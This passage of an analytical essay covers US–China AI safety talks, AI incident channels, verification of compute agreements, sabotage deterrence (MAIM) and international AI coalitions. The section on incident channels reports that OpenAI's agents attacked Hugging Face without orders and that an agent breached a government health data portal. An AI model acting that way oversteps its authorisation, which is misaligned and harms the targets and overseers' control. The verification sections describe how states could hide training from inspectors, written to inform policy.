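Excluding China creates a safety risk because Chinese hospitals and power companies can't use Mythos to find their own weaknesses, while attackers may eventually get a similar model elsewhere. But Mythos can also be used to find flaws to attack, and the US government has no way to ensure that a Chinese user only makes repairs. MacCarthy and Schonander therefore want to keep both access and export controls off the agenda.

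So far, these disputes haven't stopped the two governments from talking. The September summit went ahead despite the June order, and the Shenzhen meeting went ahead despite the new chip rules. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official who wants tighter export controls, thinks such controls can coexist with safety talks.

### What an incident channel needs

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing warns that one country could mistake another's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack, according to the newsletter aisafetychina. An incident channel is meant to prevent such mistakes. The danger is real, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July without orders, and Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. These cases contradict Bessent's claim, in his CNBC interview, that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models.

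A government can warn others about an AI accident only if it knows about it, and Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first need to require its major AI companies to report serious incidents. Even then, a company may not know what has happened. OpenAI's August report on the Hugging Face attack dates it to 11–13 July, but the company didn't discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. If the target had been in China, the US government could have denied any involvement in good faith for a week.

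Existing incident-reporting rules are poorly suited to helping the two governments warn each other about AI incidents. A 2025 California law gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, but those reports go to a state office, not to the officials who would contact Beijing. China requires network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, but it wrote those rules for breaches and failures in general, not for AI in particular.

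Weak domestic reporting could even make an incident channel dangerous. Suppose an AI agent attacks a Chinese power company from the United States, and Beijing initially thinks an accident and a deliberate attack are equally likely. Suppose also that a deliberate attacker would falsely report an accident 30% of the time. The table shows how likely it is that the attack was an accident, depending on whether Washington reports one or stays silent.

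| Share of real accidents that Washington reports | Chance of an accident after a report | Chance of an accident after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75% | 12.5% |
| 40% | 57% | 46% |

If Beijing thinks Washington reports 90% of accidents, it will treat silence as strong evidence of an attack. But if Washington actually hears about and reports only 40%, silence is weak evidence, and Beijing would be 87.5% sure of an attack when it should be 54% sure. Without any channel, it would have stayed at 50%.

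The two governments also need to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. Triolo suggests reporting cases in which an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An agent that broke into a Chinese health database without disrupting it would meet Triolo's threshold but perhaps not Chan's. A low threshold could produce so many alerts that officials ignore them, while a high one could leave each side unaware of near misses. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, adds that warnings about nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach the two leaders.

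Useful warnings may also contain secrets. To stop a runaway agent, the other country may need to know which software flaw the agent is using, and could then use the same flaw itself. A detailed account might also reveal how capable an unreleased model is. Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on how well the two sides protect such information. They could start by agreeing on a short notice that gives the time, the target and the signs by which defenders can recognise the agent, but leaves out how the model works.

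A duty that applies only to developers would also not cover some accidents with open-weight models. If someone downloads a model, modifies it and loses control of it, the original developer may not know about the accident.

### Close to the limit, or a foundation?

McGuire thinks the September results may already be close to the most cooperation the relationship allows. In his view, cooperation is harder because America is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He has written that talks should aim for more ambitious safety agreements, which would probably constrain China's AI development somewhat and America's capabilities modestly. But he doubts the two governments would accept them.

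Sisson thinks even a modest agreement could become a foundation for future cooperation. After the September summit, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported a similar view among analysts, who saw no major breakthrough but thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. MacCarthy and Schonander favour "parallel" action instead of negotiation. Under this approach, which they take from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, each country shares what it has learned and then acts for its own reasons. They allow that the two sides might discuss limits on releasing models once they trust each other more.

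Parallel action is easy to start because neither country has to trust the other's promises. But without that trust, it can't easily produce steps that a country would take only if its rival did too. If the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, sharing information about risks won't change either one's best choice. In a stag hunt it might, because each side could learn that the other is more worried than it had thought, and so more likely to hold back. Chinese leaders seem unconcerned about losing control of AI, which makes discussing these risks worthwhile, though the discussion may also confirm that the two sides disagree.

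The record so far fits McGuire's view better. The 2024 talks had no second round until 2026, and the Shenzhen understanding is less formal than the nuclear statement of two years earlier. But three summits in seven months is far more contact than the two governments had in 2025, and a channel agreed only in September has had little time to develop. If the channel is to become a foundation, the first signs should be practical, such as a written definition of an incident, technical staff on each side to handle reports, and a warning sent by one government.

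### Does any of it limit the pace?

Nothing the two governments have agreed so far limits how fast either country develops AI. The dialogue commits them to exchange views, and the channel commits them to report accidents. The understanding on military decisions restricts how armed forces use AI, not how capable developers make it. Bessent made the same point when he told CNBC that it had "nothing to do with competition" and that America must stay ahead. Trump said that "whoever wins SI wins."

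The chip controls are more likely than any of these agreements to slow development, but they are meant to slow only China. They also give Beijing a reason to treat any proposal for mutual restraint as another way to hold China back.

Sharing testing methods could have a small indirect effect if a country adopted a longer test and delayed its releases to complete it. The incident channel could make a race safer by making accidents less likely to lead to war, but that would also give each side less reason to avoid racing. In the stag hunt described earlier, where both sides get 1 if they race, a state should pace if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. If the channel raised that payoff to 1.5, the threshold would rise to 60%. The channel would still be worth having, because it would make a race, the more likely outcome, less dangerous. But it would bring the two countries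 closer to pacing only if using it raised each side's estimate that the other would pace by more than ten percentage points.

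## What would make a promise between rival states believable?

Washington and Beijing can run a channel for communicating about AI accidents without believing each other's promises about the future. An agreement to slow down requires more trust, because the side that holds back must rely on the other not to gain a lead and then abandon the agreement.

In *Rationalist explanations for war*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) argues that because war is costly, there should almost always be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. He gives two reasons why rational leaders may still fail to reach one. They may have reasons to hide or misrepresent their strength or resolve. Or they may face a commitment problem, in which one side will later have both the power and the incentive to break its promise. This can cause a war even when neither side hides anything.

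### Why a state might attack before it falls behind

Suppose states A and B divide something worth 100 in each of two years. A is stronger today and would have a 70% chance of winning a war. B is about to build much stronger AI, which will reduce A's chance to 10%. The winner of a war takes everything from then on, but war destroys a tenth of it.

If A attacks this year, it can expect 70% of 180, or 126, which leaves 54 for B. If A waits, B will give up at most all 100 this year. Next year B could get 81 by fighting, so it won't settle for less, and A will get at most 19 that year, for a total of 119.

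| | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|
| A attacks this year | 126 | 54 |
| A waits, on the best terms B would later honour | 119 | 81 |
| A gets 65 each year and B gets 35 | 130 | 70 |

Both states prefer the last row to a war, and B would gladly promise it. But A attacks because it knows that next year B could take 81 by force and so would have no reason to hand over 65.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) gives the general rule that bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more than peace saves. Here, what B can get by fighting rises by 27, from 54 to 81, while peace saves only 20. A would wait if its chance of winning next year were at least 18% instead of 10%, or if it could count on 26 next year instead of 19. Limits on B's AI, checked by inspectors or enforced by threats of sabotage, would protect A's later chances, and payments to A would raise what it keeps.

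The problem gets worse when the future is long. For patient states that expect to go on bargaining forever, Powell's rule becomes

Δ > *d*/(1 − *d*),

where Δ is the fall in A's chance of winning and *d* is the share that war destroys. If war destroys a tenth, a fall of just over 11 percentage points is enough. In the two-year example it takes 52 points. B can offer A generous terms only before the shift, but A would be worse off in every year after it.

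Fearon stresses that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it expects no attack. China's leaders could therefore believe that the United States would never invade and still dread what Washington might demand with vastly better AI. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to the period before superintelligence and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

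That conclusion depends on how far and how fast AI shifts power. If China kept a nuclear arsenal that American AI couldn't neutralise, its position would never collapse as A's does. A war between nuclear powers would also destroy far more than a tenth of what they were fighting over, and under Powell's long-run rule, no shift in power is large enough to cause a war that destroys half of it. The model therefore gives little reason to expect an all-out war over AI, and more reason to expect attacks that destroy little, such as hacking a data centre, and that delay the shift without winning everything at stake.

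In 1914 German leaders feared Russia's growing army, and Russia had no believable way to promise that it would show restraint in the Balkans once it was stronger. Fearon thinks this fear made them more willing to risk war, but doubts that it caused the war by itself.

### A promise that a rival can check

B could promise not to exploit its future strength, or it could promise not to build that strength. If B breaks the first promise, A finds out when it is already too weak to respond, but if B breaks the second, A may find out while it still has a 70% chance of winning. Fearon notes that a rising state can gain by limiting its own new strength, because this may prevent an attack. In the example, B would only have to limit its strength enough to leave A with an 18% chance of winning.

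Verification makes a believable promise between rival states possible. It can't make a rival's future intentions trustworthy, though, and a state that learns more about its rival may become more hostile to it. Powell points out that Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted.

Three long reports examine how states could check an agreement on AI: *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), and the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). They agree on much, but they aren't fully independent, because Scher also worked on the Oxford report and Miles Brundage worked on both the Oxford and RAND reports.

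All three concentrate on chips because inspectors can count them, unlike ideas, and only a few companies make the advanced ones. Inspectors could visit data centres, record what is there and install cameras to make sure the chips aren't moved. Satellites and intelligence agencies can find large new buildings and power supplies without the other side's help, though they can't see what the chips are computing.

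| Check | When it could be ready |
|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | At once, if the host country lets them in (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews | With relatively little preparation (Baker and colleagues) |
| Monitoring devices outside the AI chips | Perhaps within several months of focused work (Harack and colleagues) |
| A tamper-proof processor attached to existing chips | Less than two years to design and test one version (Scher and Thiergart) |
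| Rules for all computing in data centres | Within a few years of serious effort (Harack and colleagues) |
| New security features inside AI chips | Several years before enough of the new chips are in use (Harack and colleagues) |

The estimate of several months needs the most caution. A team might build a working device that quickly, but a government determined to cheat would attack it with all its resources. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get round both built-in and external devices until research advances substantially. Scher and Thiergart write that the vast majority of the methods they cover still need years of research.

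The two governments could verify some agreements now, but not the one needed for pacing. Harack and colleagues judge that states can already verify an agreement to pool resources for a shared goal. They say states can't yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. Even then, they expect verification of detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons to remain limited.

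### Proving what a computer did without showing it

States have good reasons to hide even strengths they want a rival to believe in. Fearon gives the example of Japan before its 1904 war with Russia, which knew its army was better than the Russians thought but couldn't prove it without weakening its own war plans. An AI developer has the same problem if it can prove what it trained only by handing over the model.

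Harack and colleagues describe a way round this:

1. Both sides inspect the data centre's hardware and then monitor it continuously.
2. While the chips work, the hardware records a cryptographic commitment, a short string that matches one exact set of data without revealing it.
3. The owner later takes the actual code and model to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and guard together. If the string matches, the owner hasn't swapped in a harmless substitute.
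4. The neutral data centre runs the agreed tests, and only the results leave it.

Some leading AI chips already have features that could produce the strings. New devices in the network could produce them instead, or both methods could be used together. The neutral data centre is harder, because it must be impossible for either side to read the other's secrets there. Harack and colleagues list it among the problems that still need research.

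Adding new features to the AI chips themselves creates a different trust problem. The two countries would probably need the help of Nvidia and Huawei, and each would worry that the other's chips contained hidden functions. Nobody can examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it.

Inspectors would also have to account for almost all of the computing. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, provides 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. If inspectors can explain 95% of them, the remaining 5% is enough for a training run of about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is less than a fiftieth of what it takes to train today's leading models, but it would still break a strict limit.

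### Small sites and better algorithms

Training takes time, which gives inspectors a chance to find a secret project before it finishes. Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to uses of thousands of chips for several months. At the same speed per chip as above, training would take this long:

| Operations needed | With 5,000 hidden chips | With 100,000 hidden chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 58 days | 3 days |
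| 10²⁶ | 19 months | 29 days |
| 10²⁷, as in today's leading models | 16 years | 9½ months |

A state would struggle to hide 100,000 chips but could more easily hide 5,000, which would draw only about seven megawatts if each used 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. If training a model on those 5,000 chips took 16 years, inspectors would have plenty of time to find them. But if better algorithms cut the computation needed for the same model to a tenth, inspectors would have 19 months, and if they cut it to a hundredth, 58 days. A detection system that is good enough when a treaty begins could therefore be too slow a few years later. That would weaken the treaty, because a state gains more from cheating when the breach takes longer to notice.

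A state could also split a large training run among many small sites, so Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres. They would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret buildings. Harack and colleagues designed their proposals assuming that a cheating state would lose little by splitting a run and that algorithms will improve rapidly. These assumptions make their overall optimism more impressive, though it still depends on equipment that nobody has tested at scale.

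People may be the best defence against a small hidden project. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of checks, three technical and three based on whistleblowers, interviews and spying. If the three human layers were fully independent and each had a 40% chance of exposing a violation, together they would have a 78% chance. But a government that can frighten staff into silence weakens both whistleblowing and interviews.

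Baker and colleagues warn that confirming that states are keeping to a technical limit doesn't show that the limit reduces the danger. For example, developers could fully comply with a treaty that caps initial training and still make their models far more capable by training them further afterwards.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

Inspectors can report a violation, but someone has to make it costly. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a deterrent in *Superintelligence Strategy* that would work even without a treaty. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. It is meant to produce stability in four steps:

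1. Each leading state believes that a rival with superintelligence could threaten its survival.
2. It therefore prepares to disrupt any project that comes close, first with covert sabotage, then with open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, with physical strikes on data centres or their power supplies.
3. Each state knows that the others can do the same to its own project.
4. Nobody makes a bid for dominance, because the bid would probably fail and might start a war.

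If a state can easily sabotage a rival's AI project, that addresses the commitment problem directly, because the state doesn't have to believe any promise about what the rival will do with the finished AI. But easy sabotage also makes it more tempting to strike early, perhaps at a project that was never a bid for dominance.

How well the threat of sabotage works depends on how many projects a rival can find and stop. Suppose a project requires an investment of 10 and returns 30 if nobody stops it. Sabotage would have to stop more than two-thirds of such projects to make them a bad investment. A rival that finds 80% of them and stops 80% of those it finds will stop only 64%. Retaliation or sanctions could make up the difference, but they would also raise the risk of escalation.

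Critics mainly doubt that anyone could tell when a state should act. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, points out that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, because everyone can recognise a nuclear attack. AI has no such line, and a state that waits for certainty may act too late. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* finds that the proposal in its current form doesn't meet established conditions for deterrence, including a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat.

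Another objection is that sabotage can only delay a rival's progress. A state can attack data centres, but better algorithms and chips spread across many places. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect these improvements to continue until a developer no longer needs a huge data centre to pass today's frontier. Rivals would then have no obvious target and might not know that the project existed.

Milder forms of attack, such as hacking, may stop working. A frontier project might use its own AI to find and fix the flaws that hackers need. Its rivals would then have only missiles left, and might hit the wrong building because they had misread what was going on inside. Deterrence also requires every important leader to understand the threat and believe it. And a state has to stop its rival's project before AI makes the project too well defended to attack.

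Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang offer a partial answer, proposing that states tell each other in advance how their responses would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and allow some transparency about what happens inside them. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) respond to critics by arguing that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned its lead into an insurmountable advantage. They think capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, so it is more useful to ask how to make those threats more stable.

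That is a good answer to people who think states could simply choose not to threaten each other, but it is a weaker answer to the problem of unclear red lines, because a threat can be likely and still fail to deter. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, separates the argument into claims that can each fail independently. For example, China might fear American superintelligence but decide not to attack, or it might attack and fail to stop the project.

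Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't reject deterrence entirely, because an uncontrolled race also raises the risk of nuclear war and they can't say which of the two is worse. They think sabotage deserves most consideration when a catastrophe or a rival's dominance looks imminent. It would also work better alongside verified limits. Two governments could choose a somewhat arbitrary red line, such as a number of training operations, and each could see whether the other had crossed it.

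Keeping up the threat forever would be expensive, and Powell shows that a state may prefer to fight if the long-run cost of deterring a rival is higher than the expected cost of removing the threat. A government that had to keep agents inside every foreign AI project for decades might eventually be tempted to destroy the projects instead.

### Paying the state that falls behind

A state may accept being second if it still shares in the benefits, which could include medicines and other products of AI, access to the best models, or chips. Fearon finds a precedent in European diplomacy, where states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too, which gave those rivals less reason to start a preventive war.

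A promise of future benefits has the same weakness as a promise of future restraint, because the leader can break either one once it is strong enough. Access to a model on the leader's computers is particularly easy to withdraw, as the American order of June 2026 against foreign use of Anthropic's best models showed. Benefits are more reliable if the weaker state receives them in advance or if the leader can't easily take them back.

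Chips on the weaker state's own territory meet that condition, but that state could use them to train a rival model. Harack and colleagues expect fear of misuse to remain the main limit on transfers of chips and knowledge, even if verification improves. The Soviet Union and Finland faced a similar difficulty in 1939. Stalin wanted some tiny islands to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they thought he would use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed.

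Chip transfers could be safer if groups of, say, 128 chips exchanged data quickly among themselves but only slowly with the outside, as Scher and Thiergart suggest. Each group could still run models that answer users' questions, but combining many groups for a large training run would be hard. A leader could give away such chips with less fear of creating a competitor. Baker and colleagues think checking how buyers use exported chips could replace some of today's broad export bans.

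Safer chips would also protect the receiving state less, because they would make it richer without doing much to help it resist a leader that later decided to dominate it. In the two-year example, B can prevent the war by giving A enough military strength to raise A's later chance to 18%, but B may not want to hand over anything that useful.

Small steps make such a trade easier. Powell describes a model of Fearon's in which states bargain over territory that also gives them military strength. They never fight if each concession changes the odds of winning a war only slightly, but war becomes possible when a single concession changes them a lot. For AI, this is a reason to exchange chips, access and limits in many stages, with checks between them, rather than in one bargain. Exchanging in stages wouldn't help if a single breakthrough changed the odds that much by itself.

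The timing of the reward matters too. In the harsher stag hunt described at the start, where a state that paces alone loses 9 points, a state has to be 91% sure that its rival will pace before pacing is the better choice. Adding one point of benefit lowers that threshold only to 90% if the point compensates a state that paced while its rival raced, but to 83% if each state gets the point when both pace. Benefits that depend on mutual restraint also give each side something to lose by cheating.

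Rivals could go further and pool their resources, so that A held some of the new strength from the start. A would then depend less on B's promises or on its own ability to sabotage B's data centres. Harack and colleagues consider pooling highly verifiable even today, because members of a joint institution normally get enough information to see how it uses their contributions. But a member might still learn what it needed from the joint project and then leave to build its own.

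## Who would join a coalition, and would it hold?

When several states agree to hold back AI development, countries outside the agreement benefit too. If the United States and China slowed down and this prevented an AI disaster, Brazil would be just as safe without having given anything up. By staying out, a country with its own frontier developer could also catch up while the others held back. Many countries could therefore want a coalition to exist and still prefer not to join it.

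A coalition is stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Economists have worked out how large such coalitions can be, mainly by studying pollution, where a country that keeps burning coal still benefits when its neighbours burn less. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) found that agreements without an outside enforcer can do little when many countries share the problem.

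### Why three is the limit

*Can International Environmental Cooperation Be Bought?* (Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge, 2008) solves the simplest version of this problem for pollution. The same model can describe AI if we substitute restraint in development for cuts in emissions.

Suppose that *N* identical states each choose how far to hold back. Each unit of restraint is worth 1 to every state, whoever provides it. A state that holds back by *q* gives up *q*²/2, so each extra unit takes a larger sacrifice than the last.

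1. A state acting alone counts only its own benefit. It stops at *q* = 1, where the next unit would cost more than the 1 it brings, and pays ½.
2. A coalition of *k* states counts the benefit to all its members, so a unit of restraint is worth *k* to the group. Each member holds back by *k* and pays *k*²/2.
3. A member that leaves cuts its restraint from *k* to 1. The *k* − 1 states that remain also hold back by one unit less each, because they no longer count the leaver's benefit. Total restraint falls by 2(*k* − 1), and that is what the leaver loses.
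4. The leaver saves (*k*² − 1)/2 in costs.

Staying is at least as good as leaving if 2(*k* − 1) ≥ (*k*² − 1)/2, which rearranges to

*k*² − 4*k* + 3 ≤ 0, or (*k* − 1)(*k* − 3) ≤ 0.

This is true only for *k* between 1 and 3. The condition does not depend on the total number of states, so a coalition can have at most three members whether the world has five states or 200. With ten states, the payoffs are as follows.

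| Members | Each member gets | It would get by leaving | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 9.5 |
| 2 | 10 | 9.5 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 15.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 15.5 | 21.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 81.5 | – |

If all ten states cooperate, each is more than five times better off than if none do. But each could gain another 31.5 by leaving while the other nine kept cooperating.

A coalition of two is relevant to AI because the United States and China are far ahead of everyone else. Such a coalition is stable in the pollution model, but that model leaves out rivalry. If a state that leaves also gains a lead over the others, any lead worth more than zero breaks a coalition of three, and a lead worth more than 0.5 breaks a coalition of two.

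*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) examines how much a state would improve its chance of winning the AI race by being the first to break an agreement. It argues that an agreement based on verification is likely to be more stable, even though members could break it more suddenly, because a defector would find it harder to build up a large lead. An agreement is also more stable if it greatly reduces the chance of catastrophe, since a defector would bring that danger back. For example, if a state values winning at 10 and a catastrophe at −50, raising its chance of winning by ten percentage points is worth 1 to it. A rise of more than two percentage points in the chance of catastrophe would outweigh that gain.

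### How larger coalitions can hold

The limit of three holds only under these assumptions. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, finds that three countries are too many for full cooperation on some problems, while as many as 200 could cooperate fully on others.

One way to enlarge a coalition is to give members something that outsiders can't have, or to penalise outsiders. If the difference is worth *x* to each state, a coalition of *k* can hold as long as

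*x* ≥ (*k* − 1)(*k* − 3)/2.

The reward or penalty needed to keep a member from leaving is 1.5 in a coalition of four, 4 in a coalition of five and 31.5 in a coalition of ten. A state deciding whether to leave doesn't care whether it would lose a reward or suffer a penalty. The other members do care, because imposing a penalty can hurt them too, and they may not go through with it.

A coalition can use a trade ban to keep its members, as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer did. Suppose there are ten states, members trade only with one another, and each trading partner is worth *t* to a state. A state that leaves a coalition of all ten loses nine partners, so it will stay if *t* is at least 3.5. But a state that leaves a coalition of three loses two partners and regains seven, so the same ban would break up the smaller coalition. This is a reason to start with the biggest markets.

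Members can also pay others to join. Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge find that payments help little if countries differ only in the cost of restraint, but can help a lot if some countries gain much more from restraint than others. By their formulas, a state that values restraint ten times as much as the others can pay five of them to join it, but it would have to give up at least 95% of what it gains by belonging to the coalition.

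In AI, the obvious government to pay others to join a coalition is whichever one most fears losing control of the technology. If that were the United States, it could offer China chips or access to models, but these would also strengthen its main rival. Money from outside the coalition avoids this problem. *Members, Joiners, Free-Riders, Supporters* shows that countries can make larger coalitions possible by paying into them without joining. Rich states without a frontier AI developer could support an agreement between the United States and China in this way.

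The calculation also changes if restraint is useless until enough states join, as in a stag hunt with more than two players. Suppose nobody gains anything unless five states hold back. A coalition of exactly five can then hold, because one departure would end the benefit for everybody, including the state that left. But the situation is also stable if nobody holds back, since no state gains by going first.

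AI may be a problem of this kind. In several of the models described earlier, the danger depends on the fastest developer, so an agreement works only if every state capable of reaching the frontier joins. That gives each state a strong reason to stay, but it also lets any of them demand large concessions for joining.

### Coalitions that form to win

In *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962), the political scientist William Riker gave a different reason to expect small coalitions. He argued that when one side's gain is the other's loss, people form coalitions just large enough to win. Suppose five equal parties compete for a prize of 100 that goes to any majority. Three can take 33 each. If they admit a fourth, each gets 25, so they won't. They might take in an extra partner only if they weren't sure three were enough.

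Outsiders don't want to join the coalition in the pollution model, whereas in Riker's model the members don't want to let them in. Which problem a coalition faces depends on its aim. If it wants to win the AI race, it needs only countries that can contribute something important, such as chip-making machines, and each additional member reduces the others' share of the gains. A coalition that wants to prevent a disaster needs every state that could cause one, including its rivals.

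### An American-led project to build AGI

American advocates of racing have often proposed a coalition of democracies without saying how it would work. The philosopher William MacAskill gives a detailed but tentative design in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He models it on Intelsat, the international satellite organisation.

In MacAskill's proposal, the founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. China could join later, but he leaves it out at first because he presumes the United States would refuse to include it. He leaves out Taiwan to make it easier for China to join.

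Members would invest in the project, share its profits and be able to buy the most advanced chips. In return, they would need its permission to train any model with more than 10²⁷ operations, roughly what today's leading models use. Countries outside the project would fall into two groups:

- Those that stopped training frontier models would be "in good standing". They would get a small share of the project, cheap but restricted access to its models, the right to trade in AI products, and a promise that nobody would use the AI to violate their sovereignty.
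- The rest would get none of this, and members would cut them off from all AI-related trade.

The choice of founders is close to what Riker would predict, since the United States either needs something from each of them or already trusts them with secrets. The offer to outsiders is more generous than his theory suggests, because it gives them a share of the project in return for not racing. But the shares are small. Countries in good standing would split 10% of the project, half of it equally and half by population. India, with more than a sixth of the world's people, would hold about 0.9%, compared with 52% for the United States.

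A US departure would matter most. Once the project had built AGI, the United States might decide it no longer needed partners. MacAskill's safeguards are meant to make leaving difficult. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, leaders of all the founding countries would have access to shutdown switches for the data centres, and the model would be split into encrypted parts that the founders could unlock only if two-thirds of them acted together.

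The voting rules give less protection. With 52% of the votes, the United States could decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, including enforcing the treaty, would need a two-thirds majority, so the United States could block them. It might also be able to pass them alone. Companies could buy up to 23% of the shares without getting votes, and if they bought the full 23% and only countries' shares counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%. MacAskill also wants two-thirds of the founders to approve major decisions, but his draft treaty leaves out that condition, so negotiators would need to restore it.

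Other members might leave because of what they had to give up. The Netherlands sells chip-making equipment to China and South Korea sells it chips, so both would lose customers under a trade ban. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that a new measure to limit China's access to chips already faces opposition in the Netherlands, where the equipment maker ASML is based.

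MacAskill wants the project to train models three or even ten times larger than anyone would otherwise build, so that it gets far enough ahead to stop and start during the most dangerous period. He accepts that this would bring AGI sooner. Outsiders would see the coalition racing while promising to slow down later.

### Countries without a frontier developer

Babic and Wong think medium-sized powers could gain influence over AI by working together, and Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) says that more of them now see the need to cooperate. Holding back their own AI development would achieve little, because few of them could build a frontier model anyway. But they can offer or withhold access to their markets, engineers and factories.

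Forethought's proposal lists threats that other countries could use to win a share in an American project. They could refuse to supply chips and the machines that make them, sell them to China instead, stop their citizens from working on American projects, or close their markets to American AI. They could also start a joint project of their own, as European countries did with Airbus, or buy large numbers of chips and offer to use them only in an international project. At the extreme, they could threaten cyberattacks, strikes on data centres or war.

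MacAskill admits that many of these demands are very unlikely today, but thinks governments would behave differently if they believed AGI was close. The violent threats would still be hard to believe from allies that depend on American protection. The economic threats are more plausible, but they have a weakness that Riker's theory helps explain. Suppose nine countries could together extract concessions worth 90 from Washington by withholding chip-making machines, and would split them equally, for 10 each. The Netherlands alone has ASML, the only maker of the most advanced machines. Washington could offer the Netherlands 20 to keep selling, which would save Washington 70 and leave the other eight countries without their main source of leverage.

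A middle-power coalition gives its members more bargaining strength than any of them has alone. Outsiders that depend on the members' goods or markets could lose access to them. But a member with something especially valuable may leave because it can get a better deal by itself. The coalition could make leaving less attractive by promising such members a larger share of the gains, and by choosing threats that several members have to carry out, such as closing their markets.

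Europe might be the natural organiser of a coalition of middle powers. Bertoldi and Buti, in *After Shenzhen, Europe Should Convene the Middle Powers*, want the European Union to hold a summit of these countries on a few concrete priorities. Writing about world politics in general, they argue that the United States has distanced itself from its allies, most recently by joining Xi and Putin for a three-way meeting in Shenzhen. They also think that neither Washington nor Beijing is willing to bear the burden of global stability. If they are right, the American-led coalition lacks a leader for now, and the middle powers have more reason to organise on their own.

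### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China already has a coalition, at least formally. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The founding members include China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). China first proposed the organisation a year earlier (Gokce, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*, 2026).

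The agreement's stated purpose is to promote cooperation and keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair". According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), Xi presented it as an answer to the Global South, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres said at the launch that every nation needed a seat at the table. A seat may be reason enough to join for countries that have no say over what OpenAI or DeepSeek builds.

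The practical rewards are less closely tied to membership. The day after the signing, Xi announced 5,000 AI training places and plans to work with the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, the Arab League and the African Union, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). He offered the places to developing countries, not just to members. None of these accounts mentions a limit on AI development or a penalty for staying out.

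WAICO could therefore last a long time, because members have little to gain by leaving an organisation that asks little of them. But its survival would not show that it could restrain anyone. If it ever asked members to hold back, Russia or Indonesia would face the same temptation as any state in the pollution model. A member might also leave if Washington made it choose between WAICO and American chips.

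China has also promoted open-source AI through BRICS, whose members include Brazil, Russia, India and South Africa. BRICS leaders endorsed cooperation on open-source technology at their July 2025 summit in Rio de Janeiro. Free models can win China goodwill and users, but they give countries little reason to stay in a coalition, because outsiders can download them too. Beijing could change that by reserving its best models for members. It was reportedly considering limits on foreign access in July, though such a policy would make its talk of sharing AI with the world less convincing.

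### The British compact

The widest proposal comes from Britain, where Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on 30 November 2026 for international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. He wants the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to sign a "Manchester Compact" while Britain holds its presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

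Burnham was responding to a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. The institute warned that AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, and that no reliable evidence shows current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). Burnham conceded that the world couldn't wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027.

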